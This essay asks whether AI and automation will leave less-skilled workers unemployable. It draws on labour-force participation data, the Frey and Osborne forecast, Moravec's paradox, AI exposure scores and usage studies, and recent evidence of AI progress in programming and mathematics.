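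Online shopping, which contributed to the fall in retail sales jobs, also created work that needs no degree. The number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million between 2013 and 2023, so this occupation gained more jobs than retail sales lost. The number of light delivery truck drivers grew by 29%, twice as fast as total employment. Carrying boxes in a warehouse isn't a perfect substitute for serving customers in a shop, particularly for an older worker, but it doesn't require more schooling.

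Higher pay at the bottom could also eventually raise the bar, because it gives shops a reason to install self-service checkouts. Acemoglu and Restrepo use these as an example of "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making the business much more productive, and so generates little of the extra income and spending that would create jobs elsewhere. The risk depends on machines becoming good enough at manual and service work. The pandemic also fell within these years, and the shift towards high-paid jobs may partly reflect an increasingly educated workforce.

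### Who got the new kinds of work

Entirely new occupations are the most direct test of whether new jobs are too hard for people to get. More than 60% of the jobs Americans did in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to a chart that Bárány takes from research by David Autor and others. Not all the job titles added to the census lists were for highly educated people. The 1950 list added "beautician" as well as "airplane designer", and the 2010 list added "sommelier" as well as "wind turbine technician".

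The level of the new work changed over time, however. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the full version of the research that matched job titles to patents, Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared eight decades of new titles. From 1940 to 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations. Since 1980, it has appeared mainly in high-paid professional occupations and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Because the professional jobs mostly go to graduates, the typical new job for people without a degree shifted from decently paid factory or office work to personal services, which often paid poorly.

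*New Frontiers* also finds that inventions that replace labour have reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than before, while the increase in demand from inventions that extend what workers can do has not grown to match. This supports part of the third premise. The new jobs that could lift someone into the middle class now require more skill than they used to.

This evidence does not support the rest of the argument, because someone without a degree could still find new work. A count of new titles also leaves out growth in old occupations. A warehouse that hires a thousand more order fillers adds a thousand jobs but no new title to the census. To find out whether people with little schooling were being left without any job, researchers have to look at how many of them work.

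### The men who left

The decline in men's labour-force participation is the best evidence from before language models that the hiring bar may have risen permanently. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers examined it in *The Long-Term Decline in Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (2016). In 1964, 98% of male college graduates of prime working age were working or looking for work, as were 97% of men with no more than a high-school diploma. By 2015, the rate had fallen to 94% for graduates and 83% for the less-educated men. The rate for all men of prime working age has since stayed around 89%, so the strong labour markets of 2019 and the mid-2020s stopped the long decline without reversing much of it.

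Some of the widening gap comes from changes in who belongs to each group. When few people went to college, many men without a degree were able and well connected. As college became common, those who didn't go were increasingly people who would have had trouble finding work anyway. A group can therefore look worse even if nobody in it is worse off than before. Slate Star Codex relays a claim that researchers checked for this and found it made little difference, but cites no calculation.

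Why the men left is much harder to establish. Alexander relied heavily on an analysis by Scott Winship of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian-leaning institute. About 12% of prime-age men were outside the labour force, but only about 1% of all prime-age men said they were outside it because they could not find work. The largest group said they were disabled, and others were studying, retired or looking after a home. Even counting men on disability benefits who said they wanted a job, at most about 30% of those outside the labour force wanted one.

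Disability benefits could account for some of the decline. The share of prime-age men out of work because of disability rose from about 2% in 1968 to perhaps 6% by 2018. Autor and Mark Duggan attribute most of the increase in claims to a reform around 1984 that made benefits easier to get. The benefits can also discourage a return to work. One of Alexander's readers described an old schoolmate with severe mental illness who was well enough to hold a job once he was on medication. If he had taken a job, he might have lost the public health insurance that paid for the medication.

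Poor health is common among these men, but Winship found no rise in illness or chronic pain large enough to explain the trend. Alexander suggests that poor health and the loss of good jobs combine to cause it. His example is a car worker with a bad back whose foreman gives him an easy shift when the pain flares up. The factory closes, and the only vacancy nearby is for a home health aide, at half the pay and with constant bending and lifting. The man's back is no worse, but he now has a good reason to apply for disability benefits. Of people who receive them, 96% say a health problem keeps them out of work, and 46% also say there are no good jobs available.

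Trade is another possible cause, since foreign competition also closed factories. Alexander cites an estimate that trade caused 13% of the loss of American manufacturing jobs and higher productivity caused the rest. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that import competition caused about a quarter. By either estimate, automation eliminated more jobs than trade did, at least in manufacturing. But Alexander doubted that factory closures explained much of the fall in participation, because participation had been falling gradually since about 1960 and the number of manufacturing jobs did not collapse until around 2000.

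He later admitted that he had relied too much on that comparison. The number of manufacturing jobs collapsed around 2000, but manufacturing's share of all jobs had been falling for decades, much as men's participation had. He kept his conclusion, arguing that the share probably fell because women were entering other kinds of work. That may be partly right, but the correction greatly weakens his objection about timing.

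Some men may simply prefer not to work. Another reader blamed video games for making staying at home more attractive than a dull job with poor prospects. Alexander replied that there was no unexplained rise in worklessness. The Council's 2016 report leans towards weaker demand for less-educated men's work as the explanation. These men had left the labour force while their pay was falling relative to that of graduates. If they had merely lost interest in working, employers would have had to compete for those who remained, and their relative pay should have risen. Killingsworth had given the same Council a similar account of weak demand half a century earlier.

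The rise in women's employment makes it less likely that the bar for getting a job rose beyond the reach of a large part of the population. Bárány's figures show that the share of American women in paid work rose from 34% in 1950 to 60% in 2000, while the share of men fell from 86% to 75%. Women were not, on average, more able than the men who were leaving work. Many took office, shop and care jobs that some displaced factory workers did not want or could not easily get. The decline in men's employment looks more like a loss of particular kinds of work that less-educated men used to do than a general shortage of work for people of modest ability.

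### Worse jobs rather than no jobs

Alexander could attribute about 3 percentage points of the roughly 10-point fall to employment problems, using generous assumptions about how many students, retirees and disabled men had been pushed out by a lack of decent work. He could find no reasonable assumptions under which employment problems explained more than half of the fall. He concluded with 70% confidence that technological unemployment was not happening in 2018, or at least no more than in earlier periods. He was also 70% confident that there were signs of what he called technological underemployment, in which machines take middle-skill jobs and push many of the people who held them into worse ones.

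In a survey of economists that Alexander consulted, most agreed that automation had not reduced employment in the past, but many also thought it was holding down wages. Alexander wondered how both could be true in a country with a minimum wage. Both can be true as long as most of the affected workers still earn more than the minimum. For example, a machinist whose pay drops from $30 an hour to $20 is much worse off but still employed.

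This may also help explain why the men left work. Disability benefits, a working wife or a paid-off house can raise the lowest wage a particular man will accept, while automation and trade lower what employers will pay him. He stops working when employers offer less than he will accept. For the ladder-of-skill argument to hold, this must happen even to people who have no other income and would take almost any job, and the record before 2018 shows little sign of that on a large scale.

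Alexander considered whether differences in mental ability should change the conclusion and guessed that, to a first approximation, they do not. He argued that if standard economic theory is right, employers should be able to create middle-paying jobs that use the full abilities of people at any level. A reader replied that nothing in economic theory predicts this, and that for most of history nearly everyone farmed, whatever their talents, and no middle-paying jobs emerged to use those talents. The reader's argument is stronger, because theory gives reasons to expect that people will find something useful to do, but not that it will pay a middle-class wage.

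Alexander also suggested that employers and colleges, rather than machines, had put some jobs out of reach. An office worker who wanted to become a nurse once needed about six months of inexpensive training and a long apprenticeship, but by 2018 needed a four-year degree. If the work has become harder, that supports the third premise. If the degree mainly filters applicants, changing the hiring rules could make the job easier to get again, even if nobody's abilities improved.

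### The military's test cutoff

The psychologist Jordan Peterson often repeats a popular claim that about a tenth of people are already unemployable. The claim is based on an American law that forbids the armed forces to enlist anyone who scores in the bottom tenth on their entrance test, which measures reading and mathematics. The argument is that the military needs many people and has every reason to find a use for them, so if it can't use the bottom tenth, no other employer can either.

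The law does exclude them, but that does not show they are unemployable. In practice recruiters usually require a score at or above the 31st percentile, so the same reasoning would make almost a third of young Americans unemployable. An army is also an unusual employer. It gives recruits weapons, moves them between countries and cannot easily dismiss them in the middle of a war. A soldier who misunderstands an order may get others killed, whereas mistakes in a job like dishwashing do much less harm.

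In 1966 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, started Project 100,000, which lowered the military's entry standards and took in more than 300,000 men by 1971. Most had scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles on the entrance test and would previously have been rejected. According to the Defense Department, about 95% of them completed basic training, compared with about 98% of other recruits. They did worse in later courses and needed more help. Hamilton Gregory, who served alongside some of them, collects much darker accounts in *McNamara's Folly* (2015), including some of men who could not follow simple instructions and whom the army sent into combat anyway.

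Project 100,000 was a cruel experiment, and it provides little evidence about the bottom tenth, since the law still kept them out. The men's later lives are more relevant to civilian work. Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger followed up veterans of the project in the 1980s and compared them with men who had scored similarly low but had never served. The veterans were more likely to be unemployed and earned thousands of dollars a year less. So men whom the military would normally have turned away were finding civilian jobs, and on average they found better ones than the veterans did.

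Employment records also suggest that many people with low scores can hold jobs. *The Bell Curve* (1994), by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, argues that test scores strongly affect how people's lives turn out. In its national sample of white men in their late twenties and early thirties, roughly a fifth of those in the bottom 5% of scores spent a month or more of 1989 outside the labour force, compared with about a tenth of those in the top 5%. The sample covers only one group in one year, and some of the men counted in the labour force were looking for work without finding it. But if everyone below the military's cutoff had been unemployable, nearly all the men in the bottom 5% should have been out of work, and most of them would presumably have stopped looking. Surveys of adult literacy also find many people with very low scores in paid jobs.

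## Why did AI reach office work before manual work?

Computers were already replacing clerks before cleaners in the 1980s. In the early 2010s, some prominent researchers expected machine learning to change that order, with machines taking over mainly low-paid work and reaching managers, scientists and artists last, much as the ladder-of-skill argument supposes. Instead, the breakthrough came from language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text, and people use them most for programming and writing.

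### The forecast of 2013

The best-known forecast is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. They estimated the probability that computers or robots could do all the work of each of 702 American occupations. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over those jobs within perhaps a decade or two, but they did not try to forecast how many would disappear.

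Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's description in the O*NET database of job requirements. They labelled an occupation 1 if they believed existing equipment could do every one of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

To extend these labels to the other occupations, they chose nine O*NET ratings for abilities that engineers found hard to automate. Three covered perception and handling objects, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two covered creativity, and four covered social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. They used a statistical program to model how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels and then to calculate a probability for all 702 occupations.

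Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest. Over 100 random splits, it scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct. If the researchers overestimated what robots could do and underestimated software that writes, the program would have learned both mistakes.

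Frey and Osborne found that the probability of automation fell steeply as wages and education rose. They expected job polarisation to end, with computers replacing mainly low-skilled and low-paid workers. Computers would replace drivers, office support staff and factory workers first. Automation would then slow, and most managers, teachers, scientists and artists would be safe until engineers could automate creativity and social skill.

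The nine ratings help to explain this pattern. On a scale of 0 to 100, low-risk jobs averaged 51 for originality and high-risk jobs 32. Manual dexterity averaged higher in high-risk jobs (36) than in low-risk ones (22), even though Frey and Osborne had named it as an obstacle to automation. Apparently a lack of creative and social demands raised a job's estimated risk more than the need for dexterity lowered it.

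Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a similar view. At a conference in 2014 he said that computers were nowhere near being good at cases that required judgement, creativity or empathy (Jones, 2023, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*). By April 2022 OpenAI had built a program that produced pictures from written descriptions. In *DALL•E 2*, his blog post about the program, Altman recalled that people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then mental work, and creative work last if at all. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote. At the same conference in 2023, he said that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought.

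### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt the expected order. Seeing and moving feel easy to people, but they take a machine far more computation than arithmetic, which feels hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation they require, and they explain why AI reached office work first by comparing computers with brains. A basic computer can add two numbers in a single operation. A human brain probably needs the equivalent of billions of operations, because it did not evolve for arithmetic. Vision feels effortless only because a large part of the brain is devoted to it. People therefore tend to underestimate the difficulty of things that almost everyone can do, such as picking a cup out of a full sink.

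Frey and Osborne described what makes such tasks hard for a robot. It has to recognise irregularly shaped objects in a cluttered room, plan a series of movements, and grip an object firmly enough to hold it without damaging it. It also has to notice when it has dropped something and recover. Many jobs require all this thousands of times a day, with small variations each time. Engineers often avoided the problem by simplifying the robot's surroundings. Kiva Systems, a company that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes on warehouse floors so that its robots could tell where they were. This approach is less practical in homes, where few people would want bar codes on the floor, and for builders and plumbers, who work in a different place every week.

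The paradox explains why robots fell behind, and they still do everyday manual work much less well than language models do office work. It doesn't fully explain why language models did so well. Drafting a legal memo takes a machine far more computation than arithmetic does. The models that can do it need enormous computing power, and the amount used to train the leading AI systems doubled roughly every six months in the decade before Korinek and Suh wrote. Computing power alone doesn't explain the gap, because developers could also have spent it on robots. Language models also had far more material to learn from.

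### Text, practice and products without a body

To show the importance of data, Frey and Osborne gave the example of the United Nations, whose translators put its documents into six languages. Developers could compare a program's translation with the human one to measure whether the program was improving. Frey and Osborne concluded that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task that did not run into one of the three obstacles they had identified. They did not expect text to also help machines overcome two of these, creativity and social skill.

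On creativity, they thought the main difficulty was that programmers would have to state clearly what makes a poem or a joke good. On social skill, they noted that chat programs failed to pass for human largely because people have a great deal of common-sense knowledge that is hard to put into words. Language models got around both difficulties. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts it to predict more accurately. Nobody has to define what makes a contract clear or a refusal tactful, because the model can learn from the millions of examples people have already written. Much common sense also turned out to be implicit in ordinary writing.

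Manual skill leaves no comparable record. A recipe may include the step of folding in egg whites, but it doesn't record the pressure on the spoon or how the mixture feels when it is ready. Video captures the movement but not the force, so robot developers must collect much of their own data. Baxter, a promising $22,000 robot in 2013, learned each new movement when a worker guided its arms through it. This method is convenient in a factory with a few fixed routines, but slow for gathering millions of examples.

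Software can also practise much faster and more cheaply than a robot. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times overnight while another program checks whether each answer works, and a failed attempt uses only a little electricity. A robot learning to load a dishwasher practises at the speed of the real world, wears out its parts, and needs someone to clear up the plates it breaks. Developers can let it practise in a simulation instead, but simulated plates don't behave exactly like real ones. Repeated practice helps most when a computer can tell whether the answer is right. This probably helped models improve faster at programming than at giving sound business advice, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

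Finally, most office work produces documents, messages or code, which a machine can deliver without a body. Once a model can write a usable report, its developer can offer that service to every office with an internet connection. A restaurant chain that wants robot cooks, by contrast, has to buy, install and maintain one in each kitchen.

### How researchers score a task

To estimate which jobs this progress would affect, researchers developed measures of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, used a rubric to score the tasks in O*NET.

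The basic test is whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering its quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. One of the rubric's own examples is an allergist's task of prescribing medication such as antihistamines. A rater scores it as follows:

1. The rater imagines an allergist of average skill with a laptop and the best OpenAI model. The model can take in only about 2,000 words at a time and knows nothing about the past year unless someone tells it.
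2. The rater considers whether the model alone would halve the time. It could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription and case notes, but a doctor would still have to use judgement and make the decision. The task therefore does not qualify as directly exposed, which would have earned it 1 point.
3. The rater considers whether developers could build additional software around the model that would halve the time. In this example they could, so the task scores 0.5.

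A task would score 0 if neither the model nor additional software could halve the time it takes. The rubric's example is an inspector's task of cleaning or repairing faulty products, which scores 0 because more than half of the work requires hands.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, usually with core tasks counting twice as much as minor ones. A job with one core task that scores 1, another that scores 0, and a minor task that scores 0.5 would score (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 0.5. The score is a rough index of how much of the work AI could speed up. A score of 0.5 does not mean that a machine could do half the job, or that the worker would finish in half the time.

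The raters were guessing about many tasks they had never done. They agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of the labels, although their averages for whole occupations were much closer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job depends on.

### Exposure and pay

O*NET groups occupations by how much preparation they need. The table gives the average scores from 2023 for each group.

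| Preparation needed | Example occupations | Median income | Human raters' score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | $30,230 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 to 12 months | Bank tellers, customer service representatives | $38,215 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 years | Electricians, barbers | $54,815 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 to 4 years | Graphic designers, database administrators | $77,345 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
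| 4 years or more | Lawyers, pharmacists | $81,980 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Exposure rises with preparation and pay until the top group, where it dips slightly. This is nearly the opposite of what Frey and Osborne found, and it conflicts with the order in the ladder-of-skill argument's second premise. Frey and Osborne gave dishwashers as an example of a high-risk job and public relations specialists as an example of a safer one. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks in dishwashing, while human raters gave public relations specialists an exposure score of 0.81, among the highest of any occupation. Frey and Osborne also considered mathematicians safe because their work is so creative, but GPT-4 rated all of a mathematician's tasks as directly exposed.

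Some of this contrast arises because the two studies measured different things. Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do an entire job, whereas Eloundou and colleagues estimated whether a worker with AI could do parts of it faster. A lawyer could therefore score low on the first measure and high on the second. But this difference does not explain why dishwashers went from high risk to no exposure. In 2013 researchers thought robots would soon be able to wash dishes, while in 2023 the raters were scoring a technology that could not do physical work.

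Higher pay does not in itself make a job more exposed. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship had a median income of about $56,000 and an average exposure score of only 0.04 from human raters, while those that take a short period of on-the-job training paid about $33,000 and scored 0.21. An electrician therefore tends to be less exposed than a worse-paid clerk. Eloundou and colleagues also found that exposure was higher in occupations where writing and programming matter and lower in those where science and critical thinking do, which may partly explain the dip in exposure among the best-paid jobs. Some of the best-paid people, such as surgeons, also work with their hands.

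### What people use AI for

The 2023 scores reflect what people expected from models that could read only a few pages at a time. More recent studies can compare those expectations with what people actually do.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched about a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2024 and January 2025 to O*NET tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of the conversations, and a group that includes the arts, design and media came second with 10%. Manual jobs such as farming and moving goods barely appeared. So Altman was right that physical work would come last, but programming was ahead of creative work.

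Claude use was highest for occupations in the top quarter of the pay scale, especially programmers and web developers, and was lower at both ends of the scale. Waiters and anaesthesiologists, whose jobs require them to be physically present, were among the least represented. Handa and colleagues worked directly from conversations, so their finding supports the dip at the top in the 2023 scores. But their data cover individual customers of one company and don't show who was asking, so a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone trying to lose weight.

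In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined such records with the 2023 scores. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it with little human involvement, and half weight if a person works on it with Claude.

Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75% of their work, and data entry workers have 67%. About 30% of workers have no coverage at all, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The quarter of workers with the most coverage earn 47% more on average than those with none, and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

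Actual use was far below what the 2023 scores suggested was possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94% and coverage by Claude was 33%. Authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Legal restrictions, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can keep a feasible task out of the usage figures.

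This measure can't confirm the 2023 scores because it is partly built from them. A task rated zero in 2023 still counts as zero, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study comparing AI exposure with working conditions, therefore warns against treating such hybrid scores as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

AI use has since spread to somewhat lower-paid work. Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* reports that American workers earn an average of $49.30 an hour for the kinds of task people brought to Claude in January 2025, and $47.90 for those people brought in February 2026. The average for all American workers was $37.30, so most of the gap remained.

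In spring 2026 Anthropic asked Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. The answers of about 9,700 regular users were typically higher than observed exposure but lower than the 2023 scores. People in more exposed occupations reported that AI could do more of their work, which suggests that the exposure rankings are at least partly accurate. But people in more and less exposed jobs expected roughly the same increase over the coming year. The survey reached mostly office workers, so it provides little evidence about cooks or builders. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

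### A new set of scores

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) updated the 2023 ratings for newer AI. It kept the test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but assumed a system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. Seven AI models scored each task after reading recent news and research about it. They had to break the task into steps and base the score on the step that takes up most of the time.

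The new scores show a wider relative gap in exposure between well-paid and badly paid work. The average for the lowest-paid fifth of workers fell from 0.18 in the 2023 ratings to 0.13, while the average for the highest-paid fifth stayed at about 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted the scores to fit records of Claude use, which gave averages of 0.09 and 0.42. In both versions, the best-paid fifth is several times as exposed as the worst-paid. The first version is probably the better guide to how exposure varies with pay, because the second is skewed towards the occupations of Claude's customers.

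The scores fell because the newer models gave less credit for software that nobody had built, not because AI became less capable. The 2023 ratings classed about 41% of tasks as needing additional software or the ability to handle images, while the newer models classed only 12% to 24% that way. Most of the newer models also identified more tasks that AI could speed up without additional software.

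Some occupations' scores changed a lot in three years. In the version fitted to Claude use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. General paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, since AI can write up a child's notes but cannot examine the child. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, largely because they work in real time. Such large changes are a reason to be cautious about any single occupation's score.

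Totals are even less reliable. Under the 2023 ratings, 36.2 million Americans work in occupations with a score above 0.5. That figure depends on giving half a point to tasks that need additional software. If those tasks got nothing, the total would be 5.5 million, and if they got a full point, it would be 74.1 million. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. The number of exposed workers therefore means little without an explanation of how the researchers counted them. The finding that office work is more exposed than manual work is much more reliable, because it appears in the ratings by people, the ratings by several AI models and the records of use.

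### What exposure leaves out

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Suppose AI lets a paralegal do a day's research in half a day. The firm might employ fewer paralegals, keep them all by charging less and attracting more clients, or give them work that junior lawyers used to do. The exposure score would be the same in all three cases.

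A score could have been misleading for bank tellers. Their job would have scored very high in 1980 because of cash machines, yet the number of tellers rose over the next thirty years.

Handa and colleagues examined records of use and classified 57% of the conversations as people working with Claude, for example by revising a draft together, and 43% as people handing it a task. But they could not observe what happened afterward, so these figures don't show whether Claude reduced the need for workers. Someone who hands over a whole report may spend the afternoon on more valuable work, and someone who improves a draft with Claude may be doing what used to take two people.

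Most jobs also contain tasks that AI is not used for. Handa and colleagues found that AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. Physical therapists' research and patient education tasks, for example, appeared in the conversations, but hands-on treatment did not. If the remaining tasks are essential, the employer still needs someone to do them, but if they are trivial, one person may be able to take them over from several colleagues. An average score does not distinguish between these cases.

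*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes task-based estimates as an upper bound on what AI could automate. It says actual automation may be lower because robots are difficult to build, licensing rules protect some professions, and people prefer a human in certain roles. But this upper bound applies only to the technology the raters had in mind, so tasks that once scored zero can become exposed as AI improves.

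*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that measures of possible and actual use are most informative together. Records of use can make AI look less capable than it is in industries that are slow to adopt it, while theoretical scores can include uses that never become practical. Even together, these measures describe only what workers do or could do with AI. We need payroll and employment records to find out whether employers then hire fewer people.

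## Does the argument survive AI reaching office work first?

The original ladder-of-skill argument does not survive, because its second premise is wrong about language models, which are not working their way up from the least demanding jobs. Defenders can restate the argument so that it no longer predicts which jobs AI reaches first, but the restated version depends heavily on how quickly AI improves from the level of a weak worker to that of an expert.

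### Karnofsky's objection

In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that there will be a long period in which only less-skilled people cannot find work. If AI took over all truck driving, he argues, more than 3 million Americans would lose their jobs, but they would find others, as displaced workers have for centuries. They would be out of work for good only if machines were better than them at practically everything anyone would pay for.

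Former drivers could do many other kinds of work. Some could care for people who want human company, and others could do intricate physical jobs that suit human hands. They could interview neighbours to collect data that is otherwise hard to get, or produce training examples of things AI does badly. A few might go into farming if richer customers wanted food from small, picturesque farms. Karnofsky thinks such jobs could pay quite well, because automation elsewhere would leave more money to spend on services that still needed people.

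In Karnofsky's view, low-skilled people become completely unemployable only once AI and robots can do everything that, say, 10% of people can do. That could require human-level language, logic, manual dexterity and social skills. An AI system that did the work of successful scientists and engineers might not need the dexterity or social skills. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA (process for automating scientific and technological advancement) and sees a "solid chance" that it will arrive before machines that can fully replace low-skilled workers. People who expect the opposite order may be assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for AI, which is also the mistake behind Moravec's paradox.

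If machines reach level 10 in office work but only level 2 in manual work, nobody in the invented workforce of 100 people can compete for office jobs any more. If there are enough manual jobs, only the 7 people at levels 1 and 2 in manual work are unemployed, and some of them may have been brilliant office workers. People with equal manual skill would have the same job prospects, however good they were at office work.

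Karnofsky's objection assumes that machines must be more capable than the argument requires. Even if people remain better than machines at some tasks, they can go without work if those tasks pay less than the wage floor or there are too few of them. For example, picturesque farms are unlikely to employ 3 million displaced drivers. AI would have to be extraordinarily versatile to leave *all* low-skilled people without work, but it might not have to be to leave many of them without work. Karnofsky's point about the order in which AI reaches different kinds of work is harder to answer, and AI has so far developed much as Karnofsky suggests, with software ahead of robots.

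### A separate ladder for each kind of work

Amodei's account of "slicing by cognitive ability" suggests a repair, because AI can climb from weak to expert performance within each kind of work without badly paid jobs disappearing before well-paid ones. Two new premises can replace the argument's first two:

1. Each kind of work, such as coding, accounting or care work, has its own ranking of people from weakest to strongest.
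2. Within each kind, AI overtakes weak performers before strong ones, though it may start earlier or climb faster in some kinds than in others.

On the single ladder, a person with ability *a* cannot compete when *a* ≤ *m*, where *m* is the machine level. With separate ladders, the person has an ability *aₖ* and machines have a level *mₖ* in each kind of work *k*. The person is unable to compete for any job only when *aₖ* ≤ *mₖ* for every kind of work. Three invented people show the difference.

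| | Coding (machines at 7) | Accounting (machines at 6) | Care work (machines at 2) | Can compete in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 5 | 2 | Coding |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 2 | Nothing |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 5 | Care work |

Ben is much better than Carla at both kinds of office work, but Carla can find a job and he cannot. If machines reach level 8 in coding, Anna cannot compete either, and only Carla, the weakest office worker of the three, can still find a job.

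The repaired argument therefore drops the single ranking of people and the claim that those with the least general ability lose out first. The mechanism is the same: retraining helps only if it moves someone into a kind of work where they can stay above the machine level, and each ladder that machines climb leaves fewer such kinds. The premises about new jobs, limited ability and the wage floor can also stay the same.

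If the worst coders were also the worst accountants and carers, separate ladders would exclude nearly the same people as the single ladder. Amodei assumes something like this for office work when he warns about people of "lower intellectual ability". People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but their scores are much worse at predicting who will be patient with a confused person or good at plastering a wall. The repaired argument is therefore more plausible for office jobs than for all jobs.

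The version with separate ladders is also harder to test. The single-ladder version predicted the order in which AI would reach different jobs, and that prediction failed. Separate ladders are compatible with almost any order, so the evidence has to come from within each kind of work. Researchers need to find out whether AI overtakes weak performers first, and how long it then takes to overtake strong ones.

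### From weak to expert

Programming is one of the areas where AI's progress is best documented. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The doubling time had fallen to about four months by April 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the speed of AI progress.

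Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour week takes a little over five doublings, or about three years at the historical rate and less than two at the 2026 rate. A trainee programmer hired at the start of that period would probably still be fairly junior at the end.

But the time horizon compares AI with skilled people on tasks of different lengths, so it does not show when AI overtook weak programmers and when it overtook strong ones. It is also hard to use for forecasting because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would.

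AI improved even faster at mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024. Mathematicians had written them to be difficult even for specialists, and the best models solved fewer than 2%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a new model, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier, which Epoch had added later.

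By November AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. A research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers within three days, according to a news digest (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). OpenAI's AI produced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Anthropic also built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Andrew Wiles had already proved that theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was the speed of the work.

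So for two years at most, AI could solve problems better than weak mathematicians but not better than strong ones. Linford's title suggests that checking has become the scarce work. Some of that checking still needs people, but very few people could judge whether a result in mathematical physics settles the right question. This fits the argument's third premise, that the new work lies above the machine level. Mathematics may be an extreme case, though, because a computer can check a formal proof.

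Games are also easy for a computer to score. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Professional work

The results for professional work are more mixed. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI's work with a professional's on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. Models beat the human baseline shortly after the benchmark's release. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that benchmarks like this one are a poor way to predict when AI will be able to do a job, because a model can do well on neatly specified tasks and still fail at the work around them.

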